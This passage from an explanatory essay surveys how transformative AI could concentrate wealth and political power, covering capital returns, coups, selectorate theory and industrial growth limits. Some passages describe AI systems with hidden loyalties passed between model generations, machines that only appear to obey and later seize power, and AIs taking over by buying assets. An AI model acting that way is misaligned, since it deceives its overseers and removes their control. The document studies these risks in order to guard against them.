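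$$\frac{W_1}{W_2} = e^{(0.18 - 0.10) \times 50} = e^{4} \approx 55$$

The second family has no reason to feel poor, since its fortune has grown about 148-fold. The first family gives up little by saving more. It starts out spending a fifth as much as the second, but after about 20 years it spends more, while still reinvesting 90%. The gap between their fortunes depends heavily on the high return. At 5% a year, the same habits would have made the first family only 2.7 times as rich as the second after 50 years. A family that started with nothing and could no longer earn a wage would have nothing to reinvest.

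Rich families have always been able to save, but newcomers keep overtaking them, partly because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money to put into it, yet SpaceX came to dominate the business. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them would rather work on their own project than on a billionaire's. If an AI model could do the work of a brilliant engineer, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run another copy. An investor could launch a hundred start-ups without having to find any founders. Gifted people born poor would lose their main way of getting rich, and starting out with money would matter more than it does now.

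Taking risks gives poor people little chance of catching up with the rich. Suppose a yearly bet on a fair coin either adds 80% to your stake or takes away 60%. The bet gains 10% on average, but someone who stakes everything has only 72% of their money left after one good year and one bad one. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if you stake about a fifth of it each year, following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time. Poor people who want to catch up have to take bigger risks than this, and most of them will go bust.

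Heirs could still squander the money, as they often have. But Trammell and Patel expect the rich to guard against this with trusts that descendants cannot spend quickly, and perhaps with AI agents that keep following a founder's instructions after the founder dies. In a world without wages, a family that wastes its fortune has no way to earn it back, so it has good reason to limit its members' spending in advance.

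All of this assumes that the owners are people. A commenter on the essay replies that capital will probably end up belonging to AIs, because they will understand new kinds of asset better than any human investor, and that the human share will shrink to roughly zero. This is a reason to expect AIs to take over by buying assets, and a fair challenge to the view that today's billionaires are sure to own the galaxy. The argument is weaker if AIs act only as agents for human owners and the law doesn't let AIs keep what they earn.

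### Why workers might keep a share

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share a good deal, but thinks Trammell and Patel go too quickly from "rising" to "100%". His main objection is that AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. It might lose 30% of its value a year, largely because next year's chips are better, and the progress that makes machines better at replacing people also makes them lose value faster. People keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting to spend. If savers want 3% for waiting, capital has to earn at least 33% a year, however much of it already exists. If the return drops below this, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

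This is a good reason to doubt that capital's share of income would reach 100%. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that ownership would be concentrated, since a capital share of 75% would still be far above anything in the historical record. But workers who earned the other 25% could threaten to strike, which would give them bargaining power that people who earned nothing would lack.

Tasks that only humans can do would be better protection. If machines could design, test and manufacture a medicine for pennies, but every prescription still needed a human doctor, the doctor would collect most of what the patient pays. As automated goods get cheaper, spending shifts towards whatever machines can't make more of, a pattern economists call the Baumol effect.

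Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a model in which this can reverse the rise in inequality. They separate hardware from AI software:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha) S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta) AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

$K$ is physical capital, including chips and robots. $S$ is all the thinking that goes into production, and it combines human thinking $H$ with the work of AI software. The parameter $\theta$ is always negative, because production needs both hardware and thinking. The parameter $\omega$ is also negative if production needs both people and AI, but it is between 0 and 1 if AI can do every essential task alone.

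As long as some essential tasks still need people, inequality rises at first, because very few people own AI, and then falls back towards its old level as AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income tends to zero. The rest of the income goes to workers and hardware owners. If AI can do every essential task, workers' share also tends to zero, and all income comes from hardware. Apart from taxes and transfers, income inequality then depends entirely on who owns the chips and robots.

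Competition may well erode the profits of companies that make AI models, much as the railways enriched people who shipped goods by rail more than those who built the lines. But the economic model implies that the money then goes to whoever owns the next scarce resource, so workers get it only if that resource is labor.

Inequality among humans can also fall if AI systems come to own capital themselves. They may build a fast-growing economy of their own while the human economy, where people still work for each other and earn wages, stagnates. Humans are fairly equal in this case because nearly all the growth has gone to the AI economy. Growiec and colleagues also assume that, without a change in policy, capital stays as unequally distributed as it was at the start. Their model leaves out the divergence between the two families, so it probably understates how unequal the fully automated economy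 would become.

Much of the disagreement is about what people will want to buy. Trammell and Patel assume that people will find machine-made alternatives good enough that spending doesn't shift heavily towards the human versions. Their argument doesn't require machines to replace every athlete and musician. The assumption seems safe for accounting, but much less safe for priests, nurses or football teams. If people who can have any manufactured object they like spend most of their money on human attention, labour could keep a large share of income for a long time.

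### The evidence so far

No economy is close to full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of AI on the US labour market so far as relatively muted, even though AI use has grown rapidly. The evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI is mixed. These findings could mean that AI's economic effects will stay small or that they have barely begun.

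The paper, from the AI company Anthropic's in-house institute, models how AI might affect the economy by 2030. AI makes GDP 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one, and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff) are unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Overall unemployment is nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

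The labour share falls in these scenarios even though the model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, well below 1. At that elasticity, adding machines would raise the workers' share if workers and machines kept the same tasks, but AI also moves tasks from workers to machines. Automation can therefore raise the capital share long before labour stops being a bottleneck. In standard models, building new machines eventually brings the return on capital back down and passes the gains on to wages, as long as labour is still needed for something.

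Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but the median answers to their survey of 10,980 American adults imply something close to the substantial scenario. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030, so even the extreme one is well short of the world that Trammell and Patel describe. Its 15-point drop in the labour share would still be an enormous change in so few years. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter asking policymakers to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

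### Taxes and shared ownership

Governments could tax the owners and give the money to everyone else. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told NPR for *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that growth as fast as the extreme scenario's would give governments options "unimaginable today". Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should get easier in one way while democracy lasts, since high pay would no longer be needed to motivate hard work.

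A flat tax on capital income would slow the divergence between the two families but not stop it. If the government took half of both families' capital income, their wealth would grow at 9% and 5%, and the ratio after 50 years would be about 7 instead of 55. To keep the families level, the government could leave the second family untaxed and take about 44% of the first family's capital income. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a highly progressive tax on capital, with particular attention to large inheritances.

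Such a tax is hard to keep in place because capital can move. If returns are 5% a year and investors send all their new investment abroad, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes less than a year. Factories that don't need workers can also be built almost anywhere. Land can't be moved, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income now, so a tax on them can't raise much more than that until resources become scarcer.

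Albrecht's more basic objection is that even if every country imposed the same tax, people could respond by saving less. Fewer machines would then get built, and wages would fall because workers would have less to work with. The easier it is to build up capital, the more easily it shrinks under a tax, so the conditions that make inequality rise sharply also shift the burden of the tax onto workers. This is a serious problem during the transition, while most people still earn wages, but it matters less once there are hardly any wages left to lose. Someone mainly worried about concentrated power might also accept a smaller economy in exchange for more widely spread ownership. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth but think it would be worth it.

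The choice between taxing income and sharing ownership matters more for power than for living standards. Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake that pays out part of the income from capital. In their model, a basic income funded by a capital tax can equalise incomes as well as universal basic capital does, but a small group still owns the machines and has a strong incentive to lobby against the payments. Universal basic capital also spreads ownership. They think people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because otherwise a few people would soon own the capital again. They also find that a tax on the use of AI models would stop working in the long run, because in their model income from AI software shrinks to nothing while hardware owners get rich.

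Control can be concentrated even when everyone owns shares, if a single fund manager casts all the votes. Similarly, if a state owned every robot and sent each citizen an equal cheque, incomes would be equal, but whoever ran the state would decide what the robots did.

### When one country pulls away

The same process could operate between countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, mostly because imported machines could make their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end once machines don't need workers, leaving each country's income roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

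The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent. Income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Delay alone can open a large gap when the leader is growing fast. A country eight years behind has about 15% less income than the leader when growth is 2% a year, but about 80% less when growth is 20%. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has modelled this for transformative AI. In its central scenario, delayed adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been, though they could still be rising every year.

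A country might also pull so far ahead that it dominates everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from growth that speeds up as the economy gets bigger, because output pays for more machine workers and they produce more output. A simple version is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the size of the economy at the start and $k$ is a constant. Suppose two countries don't trade, the first has an economy of size 2, the second has one of size 1, and $k$ is 0.01 a year. After 40 years the first is six times as large as the second. After 49 years it is 51 times as large. The formula goes to infinity in year 50, which no real economy can do, but the lead becomes overwhelming well before then. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the first country would always be exactly twice as large.

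Trade weakens the argument considerably. If the other countries trade freely with each other, they grow as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The US produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that share to around 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the US and its allies already produce more than half.

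The strongest objection is that followers can copy the leader's technology by taking apart robots, training AI models on the output of a better one, hiring away staff or stealing designs. The leader's companies would also want to sell their technology abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* therefore concludes that a leader probably could, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks this would be easier than it sounds once AIs do all the sensitive research, since there would be no human employees left to leak secrets or spy. In the commenter's view, even a small country could then outgrow the rest with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

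Copying technology across countries also equalizes ownership less than it equalizes output. A German factory full of robots adds to German GDP even if Americans own all of it and collect the profits. Technology could therefore spread to every country while the income from it went to shareholders in a single country.

National dominance wouldn't by itself put power in the hands of a few people, since a dominant country might be a democracy of hundreds of millions. But Forethought describes how power could keep concentrating. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Credible promises, or a government strong enough to keep its own citizens from breaking away, might also prevent later splits. For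 now, governments are mostly thinking about dominance between countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which split the world into rich and poor countries, and sets out the Trump administration's plans for American dominance.

### From wealth to power

In a scenario where most things go fairly well, AI improves steadily, governments regulate it in time, and AI systems are mostly friendly. Competition gradually leads people to automate every job, including management. Human wages fall to nearly nothing, and everyone retires. A large welfare state supports those who owned no capital beforehand. Inequality is extreme, and although the vast majority of people live better than they did in the 2020s, hardly any of them have any influence over what happens next.

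An income replaces only part of what work gave people. *The Economics of Transformative AI* points out that labour is the main bottleneck in production as well as most people's main source of income and use of time. Once production no longer depends on their work, people lose much of the leverage over rulers that Stead and Hobbs describe, and a government's treatment of its retired citizens depends much more on elections, law and goodwill.

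Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some "real power" even so. Power can come from being needed for production, but also from being able to destroy things, and AI may spread that ability widely. They hope that with some imagination people could preserve enough of it to "demand a say" without devastating the world. This is not very reassuring. The commenter who expects AIs to own the capital points out that engineered diseases threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state with good reason to fear its citizens might decide to reduce their number.

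Wealth is a claim that holds only if other people respect it. If a billionaire's robots obey the courts, parliament can vote to take them away, however large the fortune. Wealth becomes power over others when the owners can also decide how their assets are used, when governments need those assets more than the owners need any particular government, and when the people who live on payments have nothing to withhold in return. The owners could then get a tax repealed by threatening to move their factories, and could build over a valley even if every resident objected. Whether they could also ignore a direct order from an elected government depends on who commands the police and the army.

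## How a few people could hold political control without the rest

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Officers and soldiers can refuse an order, stall or warn the intended victims. Officials can obstruct a decree in much the same way, workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their money. Even totalitarian states, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out, need people to staff the security services, and even a rigid law takes effect only through officials who use their own judgement.

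Rulers still depend on other people after they seize power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a military coup in Ghana. The officers ended up handing power back to a more democratic regime because so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was governed. If machines could have done the work of the people who were unhappy, the officers might have stayed in power.

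### The supporters a ruler cannot do without

Selectorate theory describes this dependence more exactly. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is the registered voters, and the winning coalition is the voters who deliver 270 electoral votes. In an autocracy, the winning coalition may be a few hundred senior officers and rich businessmen.

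Suppose a government has revenue $R$, a selectorate of $S$ people and a winning coalition of $W$ people, and the leader pays supporters in cash. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a $W/S$ chance of a place in the new coalition, where an equal share of the revenue would be $R/W$. The supporter can therefore expect to get

$$\frac{W}{S} \cdot \frac{R}{W} = \frac{R}{S}$$

from defecting. The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than this, and keeps about $R(1 - W/S)$.

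With revenue of $10 billion and a selectorate of a million people, each supporter costs about $10,000. A coalition of 1,000 costs $10 million, so the leader keeps nearly all the revenue. A coalition of 500,000 costs $5 billion, and it is often cheaper to provide clean water or good roads instead, because one water system serves every supporter and everyone else. The theory can therefore explain why democracies tend to treat their people better without assuming that democratic leaders are kinder.

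If machines can fight, police, administer and produce, $W$ falls towards zero, and the leader has little reason to give anyone money or clean water.

But the coalition's membership would probably change before its size shrank. A ruler who had replaced 100,000 soldiers with robots might depend more on a few hundred engineers than on any general, and might also depend on whoever supplied the chips. These people could demand a lot in return or refuse to work. $W$ gets close to zero only once machines can also repair, supply and improve themselves.

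Oil states are a partial precedent. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites the "resource curse", in which governments that live on natural resources instead of taxing their citizens often become less accountable to them. Taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect, since a head of state who could rely on this revenue would have less economic reason to care whether citizens prospered.

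Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, so easy revenue doesn't have to ruin good institutions. Oil-rich autocrats, though, still have to hire soldiers and police, and many buy their citizens' loyalty with jobs and subsidies. Oil states are therefore decent evidence about what happens when rulers stop needing people's taxes, but little evidence about what happens when they no longer need people's obedience either.

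### Machines that obey one person

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson is persuaded by the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account, in which soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. A small faction can therefore succeed if most soldiers wrongly believe that everyone else supports it.

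A leader might not need to persuade an army of machines to obey. Forethought's report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which is far beyond what AI could do when the report came out. The first risk it describes is that such systems could replace soldiers and officials and be loyal only to one leader. This would remove people's reluctance to carry out illegal or cruel orders, which has been an important check throughout history.

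Developers could train the machines to refuse illegal orders, and courts, legislators and officers might insist on it. Forethought expects pressure for this, and doesn't think AI systems will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But a head of state often has formal command of the armed forces, and could argue that weapons have never checked whether an order was lawful. During a war scare there might not be time to settle the question. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army answering only to the president would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the wording forbids it.

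It is also unclear what law-abiding robots should do when people disagree about the law. If they obey whatever the courts decide, the judges could seize power. Today, nobody would obey a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but a robot army that always deferred to the courts would. If the robots interpret the law themselves, somebody may find a loophole that no human would take seriously. Forethought's report doesn't claim to have solved this, and mainly recommends testing the rules against an enormous number of strange cases. Telling the robots to stay out of constitutional crises wouldn't be enough, because a small force that did act would then meet no resistance.

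*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different doubt, that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. AI agents only imitate emotions and ethics and can't be imprisoned, so the usual human motives don't bind them. But a ruler wants obedience, and a machine that obeys without feeling anything would be enough. The doubt is more serious if the machine only appears to obey. The ruler could then stage a successful coup but later lose power to the AI, so the outcome would be an AI takeover after a short period of human rule.

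### Hidden loyalties

The AI systems in a ministry or an army could also have hidden loyalties, like those of the advisers in the Apex scenario. Forethought thinks executives at leading AI companies are best placed to arrange this, although officials, senior employees or foreign governments might try. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to do unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception researchers could train into AI models was basic and easy to discover. It would become easier if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because few humans would be watching and each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next.

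Davidson himself says in the AXRP interview that it might be impossible to keep a whole military under the control of one hidden loyalty. A modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems rather than a million copies of one model, and it already has serious security practices to guard against foreign spies. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should also improve.

Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not get to see how it trained its models. Both could be true if one company is far ahead of everyone else, but neither seems likely if several companies have similarly advanced AI and can check each other's work. A head of state might not bother with secrecy, since it is easier to claim openly that the government's machines should obey its leader.

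### Exclusive access to the best AI

A small group could gain a large advantage without any loyal machines in government, if nobody else had AI as good at strategy, persuasion, weapons research and hacking. Forethought expects access to narrow as frontier AI gets more expensive, and cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them, and will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public for good safety reasons. If AI systems replace a company's human researchers, only a few executives may still need access to its best models.

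Everyone else could use AI to resist, and Forethought's report accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. The report notes that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. However, three close rivals are enough to prevent any one of them from having a monopoly.

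Forethought's answer depends on how fast AI improves. A company that is six months ahead has a modest advantage if progress is slow. But if AI has started to automate AI research, the leader's system might be far more capable than its competitors' after six months, and the leader could use that time to buy more chips or lobby for restrictions on them. This part of the argument therefore relies on AI progress accelerating very quickly, which people dispute.

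Governments could also remove rivals by merging AI development into one national project. This might protect the technology from theft and reduce the pressure to race, but nobody outside the project would know enough to check its work. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the arrangement in 2025, which did very little to constrain the companies. He thinks several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

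### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

A company executive would probably have to seize power suddenly, because the law gives executives no authority over the state. There is little precedent for this, although American fruit companies helped arrange coups in poor countries. Arms manufacturers have always needed someone else's soldiers to use their weapons, and Davidson knows of none that has taken over a government with its own weapons.

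A head of state can take control more gradually. In an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until nothing constrains the leader. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The change is hard to date, so *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur in any country, including one that still holds elections.

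AI could help a few people hold political control long before anyone builds a robot soldier. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a government could enforce every minor tax and planning rule against its critics while leaving its friends alone, and Forethought warns that this might be possible without any new law. AI could also replace officials, including those who run elections, who would have refused an order or leaked it to a newspaper.

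A few people may gain political control without anyone planning it. One prime minister might automate the tax office to save money, and a successor might automate the police because robots treat the public more politely. Both might be committed to democracy. A third, less scrupulous prime minister could then find that hardly anyone left in government is able to refuse an order. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that a human ends up with the power.

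Opponents have more time to respond to slow erosion than to a sudden seizure, but they never get an obvious moment to act. Few people will protest against another small change to the rules on government software. A sudden seizure is easy to recognise, but that helps little if machines have already replaced everyone who could have resisted. The risk also differs between countries. Davidson thinks it is very large in China and Russia, since their leaders have already done at least half of what an executive coup requires.

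### One ruler or several

Forethought points out that a coup leader could later replace even their closest supporters with loyal AI systems. An oligarchy in which one member commands all the AI systems is therefore likely to become a dictatorship, and the other members have good reason to worry about this before they agree to anything.

An oligarchy would be more stable if each member controlled a separate force, or if the army obeyed only orders that several of them had approved. The political scientist Jessica Weeks criticises selectorate theory for assuming that members of a small coalition lose their power when the ruler falls, since in practice they usually have their own sources of power. A billionaire with private robot factories would be an extreme example. Such oligarchs might restrain each other simply because a fight would be so damaging.

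Whether a small group or a single dictator holds power matters to everybody else, though probably less than one might hope. Rivals for power normally compete for supporters, which gives ordinary people something to bargain with, but oligarchs who don't need soldiers or workers have little reason to seek their support. The main benefit of group rule is that the members have to agree. If a decision needs five signatures, one squeamish member can stop a massacre that a dictator could order alone.

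A coup would be most dangerous in the country with the best AI, because whoever took over that country would have a better chance of dominating the rest of the world. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argues that even if the US led in AI, it would be unlikely to dominate everyone else as long as power within it stayed divided. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and many influential Americans favour trade and democracy elsewhere. A dictator could force the same companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices or to sell them nothing useful.

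### How likely experts think it is

Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the US at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He explained it by supposing that two necessary steps each had a 40% chance, which gives 16%, not 10%, and then wondered whether to add the risk from companies to the risk from the government. The figure is weak evidence of the true probability, but it shows that Davidson, who has studied the question closely, considers the risk roughly as large as that of AI takeover, which he also put at about 10%.

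*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey on a broader topic. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks from AI over the following five years, but experts judged severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty people claimed expertise in "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits".

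For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
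|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 18.0% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and the severity scores are too close together for their order to be meaningful. As the last column shows, the experts thought that sensible efforts would more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning reckless racing between companies or states, but would cut the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often those best placed to profit from it. When all the experts picked their top three concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation,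 second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The experts' 18% estimate covers more than the chance that a few people will control the world by 2030. The category includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits, which could happen under a democratic government. Harm could also count as catastrophic in several ways, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", so a large enough financial loss would qualify even if parliaments kept their powers. The study rated an authoritarian takeover in one country as level 4, severe, rather than catastrophic on its scale for harm to democracy.

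Saeri and colleagues also warn that the participants are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried. There is also no historical base rate to check their estimates against. The study is good evidence that concern about concentrated power is common among people who work on AI risk, but weak evidence about how likely extreme concentration is.

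### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards. Rules would require AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties, and stay out of party politics when they work for a government. The rules would also prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and require armed forces to buy their systems from several independent suppliers. Technical measures would enforce the rules. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties, companies would log how people use their most powerful models, and security would have to hold even against a company's own chief executive. The third kind would give more people the knowledge and means to object, including employees, outside auditors, courts and legislators from every major party.

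Some safeguards against coups conflict with other kinds of safety. Keeping a dangerous capability secret protects the public from terrorists, but it also gives whoever holds the secret an advantage over everyone else. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups that monitor each other, and publishing mostly harmless ones, such as general strategic advice. An emergency off-switch for autonomous weapons raises a similar problem, because whoever controls the switch can also disable the army meant to stop a coup.

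The same promise can be worth a lot or very little depending on its form:

| Form of the rule | Example | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Nobody may command most of the military's AI systems alone | The legislature |
| Contract | A ministry may not use a company's AI for party purposes | Neither side alone, while the contract runs |
| Published rules for an AI model | The model refuses to help with a coup | The company |
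| Internal company policy | Several people must approve access to unrestricted models | The company's executives |

Published model rules and internal policies are much quicker to adopt than laws and contracts, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that nobody had designed the existing rules for AI behaviour with coups in mind, and that companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do.

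In 2026, AI was still governed by a mixture of voluntary commitments and binding rules. Saeri and colleagues write that developers' voluntary self-governance and regulation of developers have led efforts to manage many AI risks. They cite two voluntary measures, the commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code accompanies the EU's AI Act, which is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that matter most here. Other dangerous industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, but they describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

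The people best placed to remove these safeguards are the ones they are meant to restrain. According to Forethought's report, a powerful leader might remove many of them, but doing so would be slow and conspicuous, and many people who would take power if it fell into their hands wouldn't work for years to get it. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support the safeguards now, since none of them can be sure who would end up in charge.

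The reply is convincing as long as removing a safeguard still requires other people's help. Every democracy already has laws against seizing power, but police officers, judges and soldiers have to enforce them. If a government automates those jobs before debating the safeguards, there may be no one who can enforce the law against a leader who decides to ignore it.

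## How fast growth on Earth could destroy ecosystems

The machines that could free a ruler from needing soldiers and taxpayers could also build more machines. An economy no longer limited by the supply of human workers could keep doubling until it reached another limit, which on Earth would probably be land or the planet's ability to lose heat. Plants and animals depend on both, and they would be harmed long before the machines were. This kind of growth, called an industrial explosion, is therefore probably the most direct route from transformative AI to a mostly destroyed biosphere.

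### From directed workers to self-copying factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI only directs human workers. People on building sites and factory floors wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise each of them on the next step while replanning the whole operation. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough factors to estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Firms might become three times as productive, since the top firms already are. The number of manual workers might double as people who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work.

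These factors multiply to 12, but that may be too high. They probably overlap, because well-run firms tend to hire good workers, and doubling the workers without adding cranes won't double the buildings they put up. The estimate could also be too low. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the estimate assumes worker quality is normally distributed. If a few workers are many times better than average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would achieve far more. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and the tenfold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way.

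Robots then replace the human workers. The network of factories and robots must be able to build everything it contains, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. In the last stage, nanotechnology, the machines shrink to the scale of molecules. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than elephants. This stage is by far the most speculative, but ecosystems could be in serious danger even without it.

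### How long a doubling takes

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double in about one year. They base this on US manufacturers, which own about two dollars' worth of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year. If all of that value went into more factories, these assets would double in roughly two years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect very capable AI managers to cut this to a year or less.

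They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as good as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. This is too optimistic, because somebody also has to build new robot factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. After adjusting for this and for cheaper management, they again get about a year. This estimate is imprecise, since their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix that derives it ends with "a few years".

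Factories also need mines, power stations and roads, which the manufacturing figures leave out. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all cognitive work, that robots can do all physical work, and that no other new technology is invented. With the production methods of 2017, the fully automated economy would double its output about once a year. Construction time would slow this growth, but the doubling time would still be well under two years. It would be 20 months if half the output went to consumption instead of new machines, and nearer two years if the economy stopped using fossil fuels.

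These are growth rates for an economy that is already automated. The first few years would be slower because, if the necessary AI arrived tomorrow, there would be few robots and few machine tools for making them. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. That figure is more useful for judging the effect on ecosystems than the growth of the robot population, which starts from almost nothing.

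Growth could later speed up, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they produce more of them. Robots that cost half as much to build can double in number twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar, reasoning by analogy with other industries, expect the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. They admit they have no trustworthy data for robots.

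Davidson and Hadshar suggest a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Another commenter on LessWrong objects that nothing in biology shows that evolution found the fastest possible design. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast in which Davidson talks to the philosopher Will MacAskill, also covers the case for weekly doublings, which would grow an economy a hundredfold in under seven weeks. It seems wise not to rely on any of these estimates. One version of the extrapolation in Davidson and Hadshar's appendix has robots doubling in less than a second, which mostly shows how a learning curve can mislead when extended over a billionfold increase in production.

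### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first moves a car or runs a computer. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. So far, the heat from human energy use hardly affects Earth's temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy use at about 20 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the planet. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the sun, and the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap another 2.7.

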